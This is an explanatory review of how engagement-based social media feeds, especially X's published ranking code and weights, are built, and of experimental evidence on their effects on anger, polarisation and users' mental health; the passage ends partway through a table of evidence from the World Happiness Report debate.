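# Engagement-based feed ranking: effects on wellbeing and polarisation, and attempts to change them

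## How a feed is ranked, and why engagement became the target

A social media feed is the list of posts or videos that a platform shows a user. The simplest order is chronological, with the newest posts from the accounts the user follows at the top. Most large platforms instead predict whether the user will click, watch, like, comment on or share each post, and put the posts most likely to get these responses at the top. These recorded actions are called engagement, and ordering a feed this way is called engagement-based ranking.

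Critics blame engagement-based ranking for harm to users' mental health and for growing hostility between political camps. Researchers have tested both claims in experiments, and platforms, academics and governments have tried remedies. Some remedies change the ranking, while others, such as break reminders and time limits, try to change how people use the app. Judging these remedies requires some understanding of how the app ranks posts in the second or so after a person opens it.

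### One request for a feed

X, formerly Twitter, is the easiest platform on which to trace a request for a feed, because the company publishes much of the code behind its For You feed. According to documentation that X (2026) released in May, the servers first look up the user's recent likes, replies and shares, and the list of accounts they follow. The servers then gather candidate posts. Posts by followed accounts come from a store of recent posts. To find posts by other accounts, a retrieval model turns the user's history into a long list of numbers and each post into a list of the same length, then picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, posts from blocked accounts, and posts containing muted words.

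This first cut can be crude, because it only has to shrink an enormous supply of posts to a number that a slower, better model can handle before the user loses patience. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an outside walk-through of the code X released in August 2026, puts the pool at a few thousand posts, of which 50 remain after scoring and 35 reach the screen.

The slower model then estimates how likely the user is to take each of a long list of actions on each candidate post. As the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the model looks at how similar users engaged with similar posts, judging similarity mostly from behaviour. Two users are similar if they have engaged with the same posts, and two posts are similar if the same users have engaged with them. Age, language and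 location help mainly while a user is new. Engineers put very little of their own opinion about what makes a good post into the model, and X says it has removed every hand-written feature from its version. By JOPR's count, X's model makes about sixty predictions per post, including the likelihood of unwelcome actions, such as muting or reporting the author, and the number of seconds the user will spend looking at the post.

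These predictions are not very accurate for any one person. Narayanan estimates that users engage with under 1% of recommended posts on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. The predictions are much more accurate in aggregate, and a small improvement across billions of posts is worth a lot to a platform.

### The score

Sixty predictions do not make an order, so the platform combines them into one number per post:

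score = Σ (wᵢ × P(actionᵢ))

P(actionᵢ) is the predicted probability, from 0 to 1, that this user will take action i after seeing this post. The platform's staff set the weight wᵢ, which determines how much the action counts and can be negative. Σ means adding up the products for all the actions. Posts with higher scores appear higher in the feed.

A post's rank depends heavily on the weights. Suppose a platform counts a like as 1, a comment as 15 and a share as 30, and has two posts to rank for one user.

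| | Like (weight 1) | Comment (weight 15) | Share (weight 30) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A, probability | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.005 | |
| Post A, contribution | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Post B, probability | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | |
| Post B, contribution | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 1.09 |

Post B ranks well above post A. If the platform counted only likes, A would rank first, 0.10 to 0.04. The order changes because the company has changed what it counts, while the user and the predictions stay the same.

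In August 2026, X gave a like a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying a post's link 20 and reporting the post −234. JOPR explains that these weights multiply the predicted probabilities that one viewer will take each action, and that the formula doesn't count the likes or reports a post has already collected. Many people were therefore wrong to conclude, by dividing 234 by 0.5, that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are very rare, so they need a large weight to have a noticeable effect on the score. A 0.1% chance of a report takes 0.234 off the score, about as much as a 47% chance of a like adds.

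Several rules then adjust the sum. Ranking by score alone would tend to fill the feed with one or two favourite authors, so X reduces an author's second post to 62.5% of its score and the third to 43.75%, down to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the user does not follow lose a quarter of their score. To help newcomers get seen, X can raise one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around the fifteenth slot. A final check removes spam, gore and deleted posts, which is why X selects 50 posts to show 35. The advertising software may then reorder the remaining posts so that adverts appear next to inoffensive material.

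### Learning from the response

The platform records what the user does with those 35 posts. This record affects the next request directly, because recent history is an input to the model, and later requests more slowly, as the platform retrains its models on everyone's responses.

In this loop, a system that underestimates a user's taste for some kind of content rarely shows it, so the user has few chances to respond and correct the estimate. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, found evidence of this on a large short-video platform. For a randomly chosen group of users, the platform temporarily boosted celebrity videos between 1 and 5 a.m. that reminded viewers to go to sleep. Some of those users liked celebrity content more than the system had inferred. Their responses became training data, and their feeds kept carrying more celebrity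 content after the boost ended, which led them to spend longer on the platform.

### How the target changed

Early social feeds needed little ranking. Users subscribed to accounts and saw what those accounts posted, and resharing later let posts spread beyond the poster's own subscribers. Around 2010, Facebook ordered its feed with a hand-written formula called EdgeRank, which combined the user's closeness to the poster, a fixed weight for the type of item (such as more for photos than for text) and the item's age. Facebook later replaced EdgeRank with machine learning, and the important choice became which user behaviour to predict.

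Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by the chance of a click, and uploaders responded with misleading and sexualised thumbnails. It then switched to ranking by expected watch time, so a video that people abandoned after a minute counted for only one minute.

In 2018 Facebook adopted "meaningful social interactions", a weighted sum of likes, reactions, comments and reshares, adjusted for how close the user was to the poster. The company wanted feeds to show more from friends and family and less from brands and media. According to documents later leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen, a reshare counted 30 times as much as a like. In 2019 Facebook's staff realised that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and in 2020 the company cut the reshare weight to 1.5 while the weight on comments stayed high. Narayanan suspects that this second change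 backfired too, since divisive posts reliably attract comments, though he grants that the leaked documents cannot settle it. His suspicion is plausible in the invented example, where post B still beats post A by 0.52 to 0.26 with the share weight at 1.5, now almost entirely because of comments.

Twitter introduced a ranked feed in 2016. On 31 March 2023 it released its code and separately published its weights, the first major platform to do so, according to Narayanan's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* (Knight First Amendment Institute). A like counted 0.5 and a reply that the post's author then engaged with counted 75, according to PostEverywhere (2026), a marketing guide. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) lists ten predicted actions in that version, from retweeting to lingering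 on a tweet for at least two minutes. Narayanan was glad to find no term for pausing while scrolling, because people pause at things they would never choose to see.

TikTok, launched in 2016, went furthest from the subscription model. Its main feed does not need the user to follow anyone. TikTok decides whom to show each video to based on how people respond to it, and even not swiping away counts as a response. The company says that watching a video to the end is a strong signal. Facebook and Instagram have since started showing more posts from strangers. Choosing whom to follow, which used to be users' main control over their feeds, now has less effect on what they see.

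### What outsiders know in 2026

Far more is publicly known about how X ranks its feed than about how any other company does. X published a new version of its code on 20 January, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported, and updated it in May. The release of 13 August added working weights and the code that filters posts, according to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026). The weights keep changing. Mick, who tracks each release, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in early December, when a like was weighted at 0.708.

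Some of these adjustments respond to complaints about what the feed promotes. In August X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, said the reply prediction was the largest cause of "ragebait", posts written to provoke anger, because angry replies led people to see more of the same. Bier's remedy, quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), was a "15x boost" to that prediction for friends' posts. By JOPR's reading, the published code only quadruples the reply weight, adding 15 to the usual 5, and does so only for original posts where the author and reader follow each other.

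X is also moving towards passive signals. The August code gave 0.004 points for each predicted second of viewing, so 125 predicted seconds counted as much as a like predicted with certainty. In October Elon Musk, the platform's owner, said that X was developing models to predict viewing time better and to identify posts that people read to the end. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) noted that X had not explained the rollout or how much weight these signals would have relative to the existing ones.

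Even full publication of code and weights leaves much about the ranking unknown. The most important preferences are inside the trained model, as Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* points out, and reading the code does not reveal them. In 2023 Twitter withheld its trained models and the data behind them, citing privacy. X's May release included a small pre-trained model that outsiders can run, but they still cannot reproduce a given user's feed.

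Public information about the other large platforms is older and less complete. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, keeps its recommendation code closed, and YouTube relies mainly on access programmes for researchers, according to IT之家's *马斯克推动X全面开源，称“完全透明才能赢得信任”* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. The Haugen leak made Facebook's weights public, but only up to 2020. Accounts of YouTube and TikTok are based on company papers, documentation and press reports from 2023 or earlier. The general template has probably survived, since the platforms' systems have always been more alike than different, but nobody outside the companies can check the current weights.

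### Why engagement, and what it misses

Engagement helps software rank a feed because every post shown produces an immediate record of what the user did. A platform's managers may also want loyal users, advertising income and perhaps a healthy public sphere, but these goals don't help software decide which of 2,000 posts to show one person at a given moment. In a Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan gives the example of someone who watches TikTok for an hour a day over four years, skips half of the videos, and leaves records on more than half a million of them. Surveys and thumbs-down buttons produce a tiny fraction of that data, which is the reason YouTube's engineers gave in 2016 for training on watches instead of explicit ratings.

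Engagement is also quick to test, since a company can give a new ranking to a random sample of users and see within days whether they open the app more often. It tracks income too, because people who stay longer and come back see more adverts. Edelson argues in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them* that business models drive feed design in general, and that the safest choice is sometimes not the most profitable. Engagement also appeals to engineers because ranking posts by data means no employee has to decide which ones deserve to rise.

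A user's action is only indirect evidence that a post was worth their time. Engagement-based ranking relies on what economists call revealed preference, the assumption that people want what they choose. A stated preference is what they say they want when asked. The two can differ when the choice is a half-second reflex. For example, a user may dwell on an infuriating video and regret it later. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's users did not prefer the political tweets its ranking picked for them.

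Short tests have a similar weakness, because they favour effects that appear quickly. Facebook once ran an unusually long test of notifications and found that sending more of them raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. Most changes are never tested for that long. In early 2021 the company used surveys of its users to train a model to recognise posts that were "bad for the world". Demoting those posts worked, but people opened the app less often, and Facebook deployed a weaker version. Engagement is still a useful signal, since people mostly like posts they enjoy. It remains unclear how far engagement differs from what users value, and whether the difference does measurable harm.

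### Reading the experiments

People who spend hours on social media may be unhappier than others because of the feed, or they may scroll because they are unhappy. Researchers can separate these explanations by random assignment, but not by comparing heavy and light users. They randomly choose who gets a changed feed, a time limit or weeks without Facebook, and who carries on as before. With enough people, the two groups start out alike on average in every respect, including those nobody measured, so a later difference larger than chance would produce is the effect of the change.

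Engagement-ranked feeds are usually compared with chronological ones. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, treat the chronological feed as one with the algorithm "switched off". This is a useful shorthand, but on a platform like X, switching to the chronological feed also removes posts by strangers, so the comparison measures the combined effect of removing those posts and changing the order. Chronological order also has its own biases, such as favouring accounts that already have many followers.

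Experiments that randomly assign users to different feeds assume that one user's feed does not affect another user's outcome. This limitation matters particularly for politics. If ranking coarsens public debate for everybody, users with the changed feed are exposed to the same coarser debate as everyone else, and the experiment will miss that part of the harm.

Studies measure wellbeing and attitudes on different scales, so researchers often convert their results into standard deviations (SDs). The SD is the typical spread of a measure across people. If the measure is bell-shaped, about two-thirds of people fall within one SD of the average. An effect of 0.1 SD would move someone from the middle of the group to ahead of about 54% of it. That is too small to notice in a friend, though it may matter across a population. A few people may also be affected much more than the average.

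The standard measure of political hostility is the feeling thermometer, a survey question on which people rate how warmly they feel towards a group, from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Affective polarisation is the gap between a person's rating of their own side and their rating of the other. For example, a hypothetical respondent who rates their own party 70 and the opposing party 30 has a gap of 40 degrees. If a changed feed raises the opposing party's rating to 32, the gap falls to 38, and if the SD of the gap in that sample is 25 degrees, the effect is 0.08 SD. The gap would also fall to 38 if the respondent's rating of their own party dropped to 68, so it is worth checking which rating changed.

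## What engagement ranking promotes, and how it differs from what users say they want

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, built a mathematical model of feed use in which the platform wants only to make its users happy. Profit plays no part in what goes wrong. The platform fails because it can observe how much people consume but not how much good it does them. The model is built around the example of a host whose guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The host may conclude that the guest would like more, when the guest may be hoping that somebody will take the bowl away. The host would probably have been right if the bowl had held salad.

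### Two selves in one user

The model splits the user in two. An impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen. A reflective self looks ahead, and the model counts its preferences as the person's real ones. Four numbers describe a session:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self, while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing in that time.
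- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the user moves on to the next item without deciding anything. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A session has two phases. At first the reflective self is interested. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item is worth v − W more than the alternative. Then the reflective self has had enough, but the user can leave only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self. That adds p/(1 − p) items on average, each costing the user W in lost time. Together:

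items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

The reflective self foresees all this, and the user does not open the app if the net value would be negative. Here are some invented cases with v = 3 and W = 1.

| Content | p | q | Items per session | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.80 | 5 | 10 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 6 |
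| More moreish still | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| Too moreish | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.89 | 9 | 18 |

A nine-item session can be worth 6 or 18 to the user, and a platform that records only session length cannot tell which. If its engineers keep choosing content that lengthens sessions, and only p is changing, they will push sessions to about 15 items, where the net value to the user is zero. If sessions get slightly longer than that, the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

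Raising p is not always bad, because more gripping content is often also better. Suppose v rises from 3 towards 4 as p rises from 0 towards 1, with q still at 0.8. The net value then grows until p is about 0.55 and falls afterwards, but sessions keep getting longer until p is about 0.94, where the net value reaches zero. Engagement can also be misleading when the impulsive self plays no part. For example, a long series of tutorials may hold someone's attention for longer than the one short video that would have solved the problem.

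Engagement is a good guide if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a platform that maximises engagement then costs the user at most

2βT + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

compared with the best content it could have chosen. Here α is the highest p of any content on offer, β is the furthest that average value strays from a typical level v₀, and T is the session length with the best content. If α and β are both 0.05, v₀ is 3 and T is 5, the loss is at most 0.66, out of a possible net value of about 10.

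Platforms cannot observe these numbers directly, but they can ask users how sessions felt. If users rate longer sessions as better, engagement is probably a fair guide to what they value. If ratings rise with session length and then fall, the content is probably valuable but too hard to stop consuming.

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, a 2023 experiment, provides some direct evidence of this difference. It compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more, but they felt their time was less well spent and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again.

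### What Twitter's ranking picked out

Researchers had known for some time that hostility attracts engagement. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) found this link on Facebook and Twitter. Its data were correlational, however, and could not show what the ranking contributed, since people may just follow angry accounts.

Milli and colleagues addressed that objection in their audit by comparing two feeds for each person. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from each participant's ranked feed, covering the page so that the participant could not read them yet. The team also fetched the first ten tweets from the participant's chronological feed. Participants then rated all the tweets, mixed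 together in random order. They judged what emotions each tweet's author was expressing, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged how partisan the tweet was, whether it was hostile to the other side, and whether it made them feel better or worse about each side.

| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed, in SDs |
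|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by reader, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Anger felt by reader, political tweets | +0.37 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about own side | +0.08 |
| Wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
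| Wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

Tweets in the ranked feed also expressed more sadness and anxiety. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked feed to make readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, reasoning that platforms keep the rankings that bring people back. Readers did feel happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious. The team also had GPT-4, a language model, label the same tweets. Its results for the content were broadly similar, so those findings do not depend on participants misreading the tweets.

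The last two rows of the table matter most for the two-selves model. Twitter's internal tests had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed. If time spent were a good measure of what people want, users should have rated the ranked feed's tweets clearly higher. They rated them only slightly higher overall, and rated the political ones lower. By users' own ratings, then, the ranking was somewhat useful overall but failed on political tweets, where it also amplified anger most.

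The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users overall, and rating twenty tweets one by one is not much like scrolling. The audit also measured reactions to single tweets, and those reactions may fade within the hour.

### Letting users' ratings set the order

Milli and colleagues used the same ratings to simulate a feed based on users' stated preferences. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted tweets like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want them, then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. This feed had less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's ranking, and more happiness.

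Most of the political improvement in the feed ranked by users' stated preferences came from showing fewer tweets by their political opponents. Compared with the engagement feed, it contained less hostility towards the user's own side but about as much towards the other side, and it did not significantly change how users felt about either. When asked what they want to see, people seem to choose political content they agree with, including attacks on their opponents.

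This may be partly because each feed drew on only about twenty tweets, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement, which may have left few civil tweets from opponents to choose. When the team broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed contained far less hostility and no longer tilted towards the user's own side. Milli and colleagues also point to earlier work on Facebook by Agan and colleagues, who defined people's own group by race or religion and found that ranking by stated preference reduced the tilt towards that group. People may be more deliberate about avoiding political opponents than about avoiding other outsiders.

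### Hiding toxic posts

The audit shows which tweets a ranking selects, but not whether hostile posts make people use a platform more. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* by hiding such posts. In July 2022 they recruited 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, mostly through Twitter adverts, to install a browser extension without telling them its exact purpose. For the first two weeks the extension only recorded what users did. For the next six weeks it hid toxic posts and comments from 391 of them, usually within half a second.

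The extension used a classifier to score each text's toxicity from 0 to 1, an estimate of the share of readers who would call it rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. It hid any text that scored above 0.3. (*How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), a ProMarket summary by one of the researchers, gives the threshold as 0.2.) This removed about 7% of the text items on the three sites and cut the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%. The platforms could not detect the hiding and kept sending equally toxic material to both groups.

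People then used the platforms less. Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9%, and time on YouTube by 7%. Time on Twitter did not change detectably, but people opened it less often. Facebook offered 27% fewer adverts and Twitter about 6% fewer, though the evidence for Twitter is weaker. Clicks on adverts fell by roughly a fifth on both, though the extension could only infer a click from someone leaving for an unrelated site soon after an advert appeared. People opened 24% fewer comment sections on Facebook and 13% fewer on Twitter. They liked and posted about as much as before, perhaps because those actions are public and can look like endorsement.

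Participants replaced some of the lost time with 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, mainly social media such as Reddit. Their own posts and comments also became 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter.

These effects are modest. An index of all the engagement measures fell by 0.054 SD, and under a more cautious statistical method this result is only marginally significant, although the effect on Facebook remains significant. Hiding any posts that a ranking has chosen might also reduce use, whatever their tone. Against that explanation, the mix of topics barely changed, and the researchers found a similar effect in a separate experiment that involved no ranking.

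In that second experiment, 4,120 people transcribed a post that was either toxic or a milder version of the same sentence. They could click to see the comments underneath, but weren't paid for doing so. The toxic versions raised the share who clicked by 6 percentage points, from about a third. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues then asked people how much they would want to be paid to transcribe 100 similar posts. Those who had seen a hateful post asked for $0.62 more than those who had seen its mild version, and found the posts less entertaining. A profane insult made no difference to how much people asked for, and they found it more entertaining than a polite rebuke.

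The hateful post resembles the crisps because it drew more clicks from people who wanted less of it. But the evidence that toxicity leaves users worse off is considerably weaker than the evidence that it raises engagement. The difference in price is no longer statistically significant when Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues exclude their pilot participants, and they left the claim about users' welfare out of the abstract of their May 2026 revision.

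Users' engagement with toxic content depends on their tastes as well as the ranking. In an experiment covering 8 million users of a TikTok-like platform in India, Kalra (2025) replaced the ranking with randomly chosen posts. Users shown random posts saw 27% less toxic content and used the platform 35% less, but they shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts they saw.

### Feeds and personal values on X

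Asking whether someone wants more tweets like this one still captures a fairly quick reaction. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared feeds with users' basic values, which change more slowly. In September and October 2024, the researchers surveyed 715 American users of X about 19 values, such as caring, tradition and universal concern, from a widely used scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. A browser extension collected each person's For You feed and the posts available from accounts they followed, and a language model labelled the values each post expressed.

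The researchers then correlated each user's ranking of the values with the values in the posts, on a scale from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). The posts from followed accounts matched users' values moderately well, at 0.30. The values that X's ranking amplified among those posts had a slightly negative correlation with users' values, at −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive. The ranking promoted posts expressing tradition, rule-following and security, and demoted posts expressing care for others.

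Replies may explain part of this. The posts people liked or reposted tended to match their values (correlations of 0.22 to 0.41), but the posts they replied to hardly did (0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats). Since X weights replies heavily, people who argue with objectionable posts may be shown more of them.

That explanation is plausible but untested. The analysis of people's own engagement covers 961 actions by 149 people. Replies made up 6.8% of recorded engagement, so only about 65 of those actions would be replies. Epstein told 404 Media that the party gap might instead reflect a larger supply of right-wing posts on X. Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage*, a press article about the study, overstates the data by reporting that users engage more with content they disagree with. Likes and reposts, which were much more common than replies, did not show that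 pattern.

The correlations also do not show that users disliked the posts, since someone who puts caring first may be happy to read about tradition. The study does establish that a feed built on values would look different. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reached the same conclusion by letting users weight the values they wanted to see. Epstein worries that such feeds could become echo chambers, a risk the stated-preference feed also carried.

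### From amplified to harmful

It is fairly well established that engagement-based ranking amplifies anger, at least on Twitter, but much less certain that this amplification harms people. A 2024 experiment on Bluesky, a smaller platform, also found that engagement-based ranking amplified moral outrage and political content.

People may value posts that upset them. Someone following a war or a court case can be angry at the news and still want to read it. In an earlier version of their audit, Milli and colleagues suggested that users might prefer divisive content even after reflection, and the hostility that remained in the stated-preference feed suggests that some do. The two-selves model cannot settle this, because it assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the true ones.

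Surveys are also an imperfect measure of what users want on reflection. Respondents may give the answer that sounds responsible or that they think the researchers want, and by the fifteenth tweet they may be answering carelessly. Economists have traditionally trusted behaviour over survey answers for such reasons. Milli and colleagues excluded people who failed attention checks but could not rule out fatigue. Still, the answers seem to contain useful information. The team cites a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms, who agreed that many companies already use predicted survey answers in their rankings and that this can improve user retention. Answers given only to please a researcher would be unlikely to improve retention.

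Ranking also shapes the chronological feed that the audit used for comparison. People tend to follow accounts that a ranked feed has already shown them. Users who have learnt that angry posts spread further will also write angrier posts, which appear in chronological feeds too. Both effects would make the audit's estimate of ranking's long-run impact too low.

Removing content that a ranking promotes but users dislike may not help them. The final survey in the 742-user experiment found no significant change in wellbeing, though only about half of the participants answered it. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment in which participants' symptoms of anxiety and depression got worse when toxic posts were filtered out.

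## Social media use and mental health: what the experiments show

Instead of only filtering posts, researchers can have people leave a platform entirely and see whether they feel better. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest such test. A team of independent academics and Meta researchers paid Americans to leave Facebook or Instagram in the weeks before the 2020 presidential election.

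### Leaving Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Meta put invitations at the top of millions of users' feeds. Users could join if they were willing to deactivate their account for $25 a week. The main analysis covers 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who had used the platform for at least 15 minutes a day. The team randomly chose 27% of them and offered each $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks. The other 73%, the control group, got $25 to stay off it for the first week only.

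The control group also deactivated for a week. This cut the difference between the groups to five weeks, but it meant that everyone deactivated and got paid, so the groups differed only in how long they were asked to stay off the platform and how much they were paid. Otherwise, people who know they are in a trial of quitting may report feeling better because they think they should, and people who never had to quit may be less willing to finish the surveys. After the first week, about 90% of the control group used the platform on a typical day, compared with 15 to 20% of those still being paid to stay away. The estimates adjust for people who came back early.

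Just after the election, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed and anxious over the past four weeks, on a five-step scale from "never" to "all of the time". The team combined the three answers into an index.

| Improvement from leaving, in SDs | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Index of all three | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| Happiness | 0.064 | 0.044 |
| Depression | 0.039 | 0.026 |
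| Anxiety | 0.028 | 0.024 |
| p-value for the index | below 0.001 | 0.016 |
| q-value for the index, corrected for multiple tests | 0.002 | 0.139 |

The correction matters because the project was mainly about politics, and the index was one of 61 outcomes the team had listed in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, about three of 61 tests would look significant even if leaving had no effect. The q-value is roughly the share of false positives to expect among all results at least as strong as a given result. It is 0.2% for Facebook and about 14% for Instagram, which is well above the team's 5% limit. A reader interested only in mood could defend using the uncorrected figure, but the Instagram result is still much less certain than the Facebook one.

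Facebook's effect came mainly from people aged 35 and over. On Instagram, women aged 18 to 24 improved by 0.111 SD, while the estimates for every other group were less than half as large and indistinguishable from zero. This fits the common worry about Instagram and young women, but the team had not planned the comparison in advance, and the differences between the four Instagram groups fell just short of significance (p = 0.062). Heavy users did not gain detectably more than light users, though they would be expected to if harm increased with use.

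Participants spent most of the freed time on other apps. Tracking data from over a quarter of the Facebook group show that leaving cut Facebook use by 37 minutes a day but total app use by only 9 minutes. People who left Instagram freed 20 minutes a day and spent all of it on other apps. The experiment therefore compares Facebook or Instagram with a mixture of alternatives such as TikTok, YouTube and web browsing. In a newspaper article about the results, *Could a social media detox improve our well-being?*, Allcott and Gentzkow (2025) accept that blocking more apps might have had a larger effect. The sample is also unusual, since fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the experiment, and it contains no minors.

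### Two earlier estimates

Allcott and Gentzkow had run a smaller version with two other economists in 2018, paying some of 1,661 Facebook users to quit for the four weeks before the midterm elections. Those who quit became happier, less anxious and less depressed. They also knew less about the news and were less politically polarised. Their wellbeing improved by about 0.09 standard deviations, according to data in Jané (2024), *A Statistical Interrogation of “The Case for Causality, Part 1”*. The unhappiest people gained most from quitting in 2018, but not in 2020.

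The other estimate comes from Facebook's staged opening to American colleges in 2004 and 2005, which let the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compare students who had just got access with students at colleges still waiting. Mental health worsened by 0.085 SD where Facebook arrived. The rollout was not random, so the result depends on the assumption that students' mental health would otherwise have changed in similar ways in both groups. Facebook had no news feed at the time, so engagement-based ranking did not cause the decline.

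These three studies covered different people and products, and their estimates range from 0.04 to 0.09 SD. Estimates from smaller trials vary much more. Allcott and colleagues found seven earlier experiments in which people gave up social media for at least a week. The effects ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 SD, with a weighted average of 0.11 SD. The largest came from a trial of 140 people and had a very wide margin of error.

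### How much is 0.06 SD?

An improvement of 0.060 SD would move the median Facebook user from the 50th percentile of the index to the 52.4th. Averaged over both platforms and all three questions, the change equals about 4 people in 100 saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness improve wellbeing by 0.27 SD on average, so leaving Facebook had about a fifth of that effect.

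Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University and a prominent sceptic, thinks effects this small should not count. *No, That Viral Study Doesn't Show You Can Improve Your Mental Health* (Nicastro, 2025) gives his thresholds as 0.21 SD for distinguishing a real psychological effect from noise and 0.41 SD for an effect people might notice. Nearly every treatment in the comparison above would fall below the higher threshold, since the averages for the nine types range from 0.16 to 0.42 SD. Ferguson's stronger argument is that large samples make small biases statistically significant as well as small effects. If people who stayed away for longer felt slightly more obliged to report an improvement, that alone might produce an effect of 0.06 SD. The one-week control group makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. He also correctly objects that three survey questions are not a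 clinically validated measure of depression or anxiety.

An average also leaves open who gains. Here are three invented ways for 1,000 people who quit to improve by 0.06 SD on average:

- All 1,000 improve by 0.06 SD.
- Fifty improve by 1.2 SD, and the other 950 do not change.
- A hundred improve by 1 SD, 400 get worse by 0.1 SD, and 500 do not change.

In the first case the platform is a trivial nuisance. In the other two it seriously harms a minority, and in the third it also slightly benefits many more people. The trial's result would be 0.06 SD in all three cases, because researchers never see how the same person would have felt in the other group. They can only compare averages for the subgroups they think to look at.

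Some evidence suggests that effects are uneven. In one trial, 220 distressed young people aged 17 to 25 either limited their social media use to an hour a day for three weeks or carried on as usual, and those who cut down became less depressed and anxious. *Reduced Social Media Use Improves Well-Being in High-Risk Young Adults* (Psychiatric News, 2026) summarises a newer study that also points to benefits for heavy users who already have symptoms. Bernard (2026), in *Researchers Embrace Complexity in Social Media and Teen Mental Health*, describes a Dutch team that questioned 479 teenagers every day for 100 days about wellbeing, self-esteem and closeness to friends. For almost 60% of them, heavier use went with worse results on at least two of the three measures and better results on none. Another 13.6% had a mixture of better and worse results. These are correlations, so they don't show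 that heavier use caused the differences.

### The World Happiness Report dispute

The experiments so far provide little evidence about adolescents, who are at the centre of the public argument. The editors of the *World Happiness Report 2026* (Helliwell, Layard and colleagues), an annual publication from Oxford, asked two leading critics of social media, Haidt and Rausch, to set out their case, then invited papers offering other perspectives. *Social media is harming adolescents* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026) presents seven lines of evidence.

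| Line of evidence | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Young people's own accounts | 34% of Americans aged 18–27 wish Instagram had never existed; 50% say so of X | People can misjudge what causes their troubles |
| Parents, teachers and clinicians | 44% of American parents call social media the worst influence on teenagers' mental health | Public debate may shape what adults notice |
| Company documents | In a 2020 test by Meta, people who left Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness | Meta dismissed the findings as "tainted" by media coverage |
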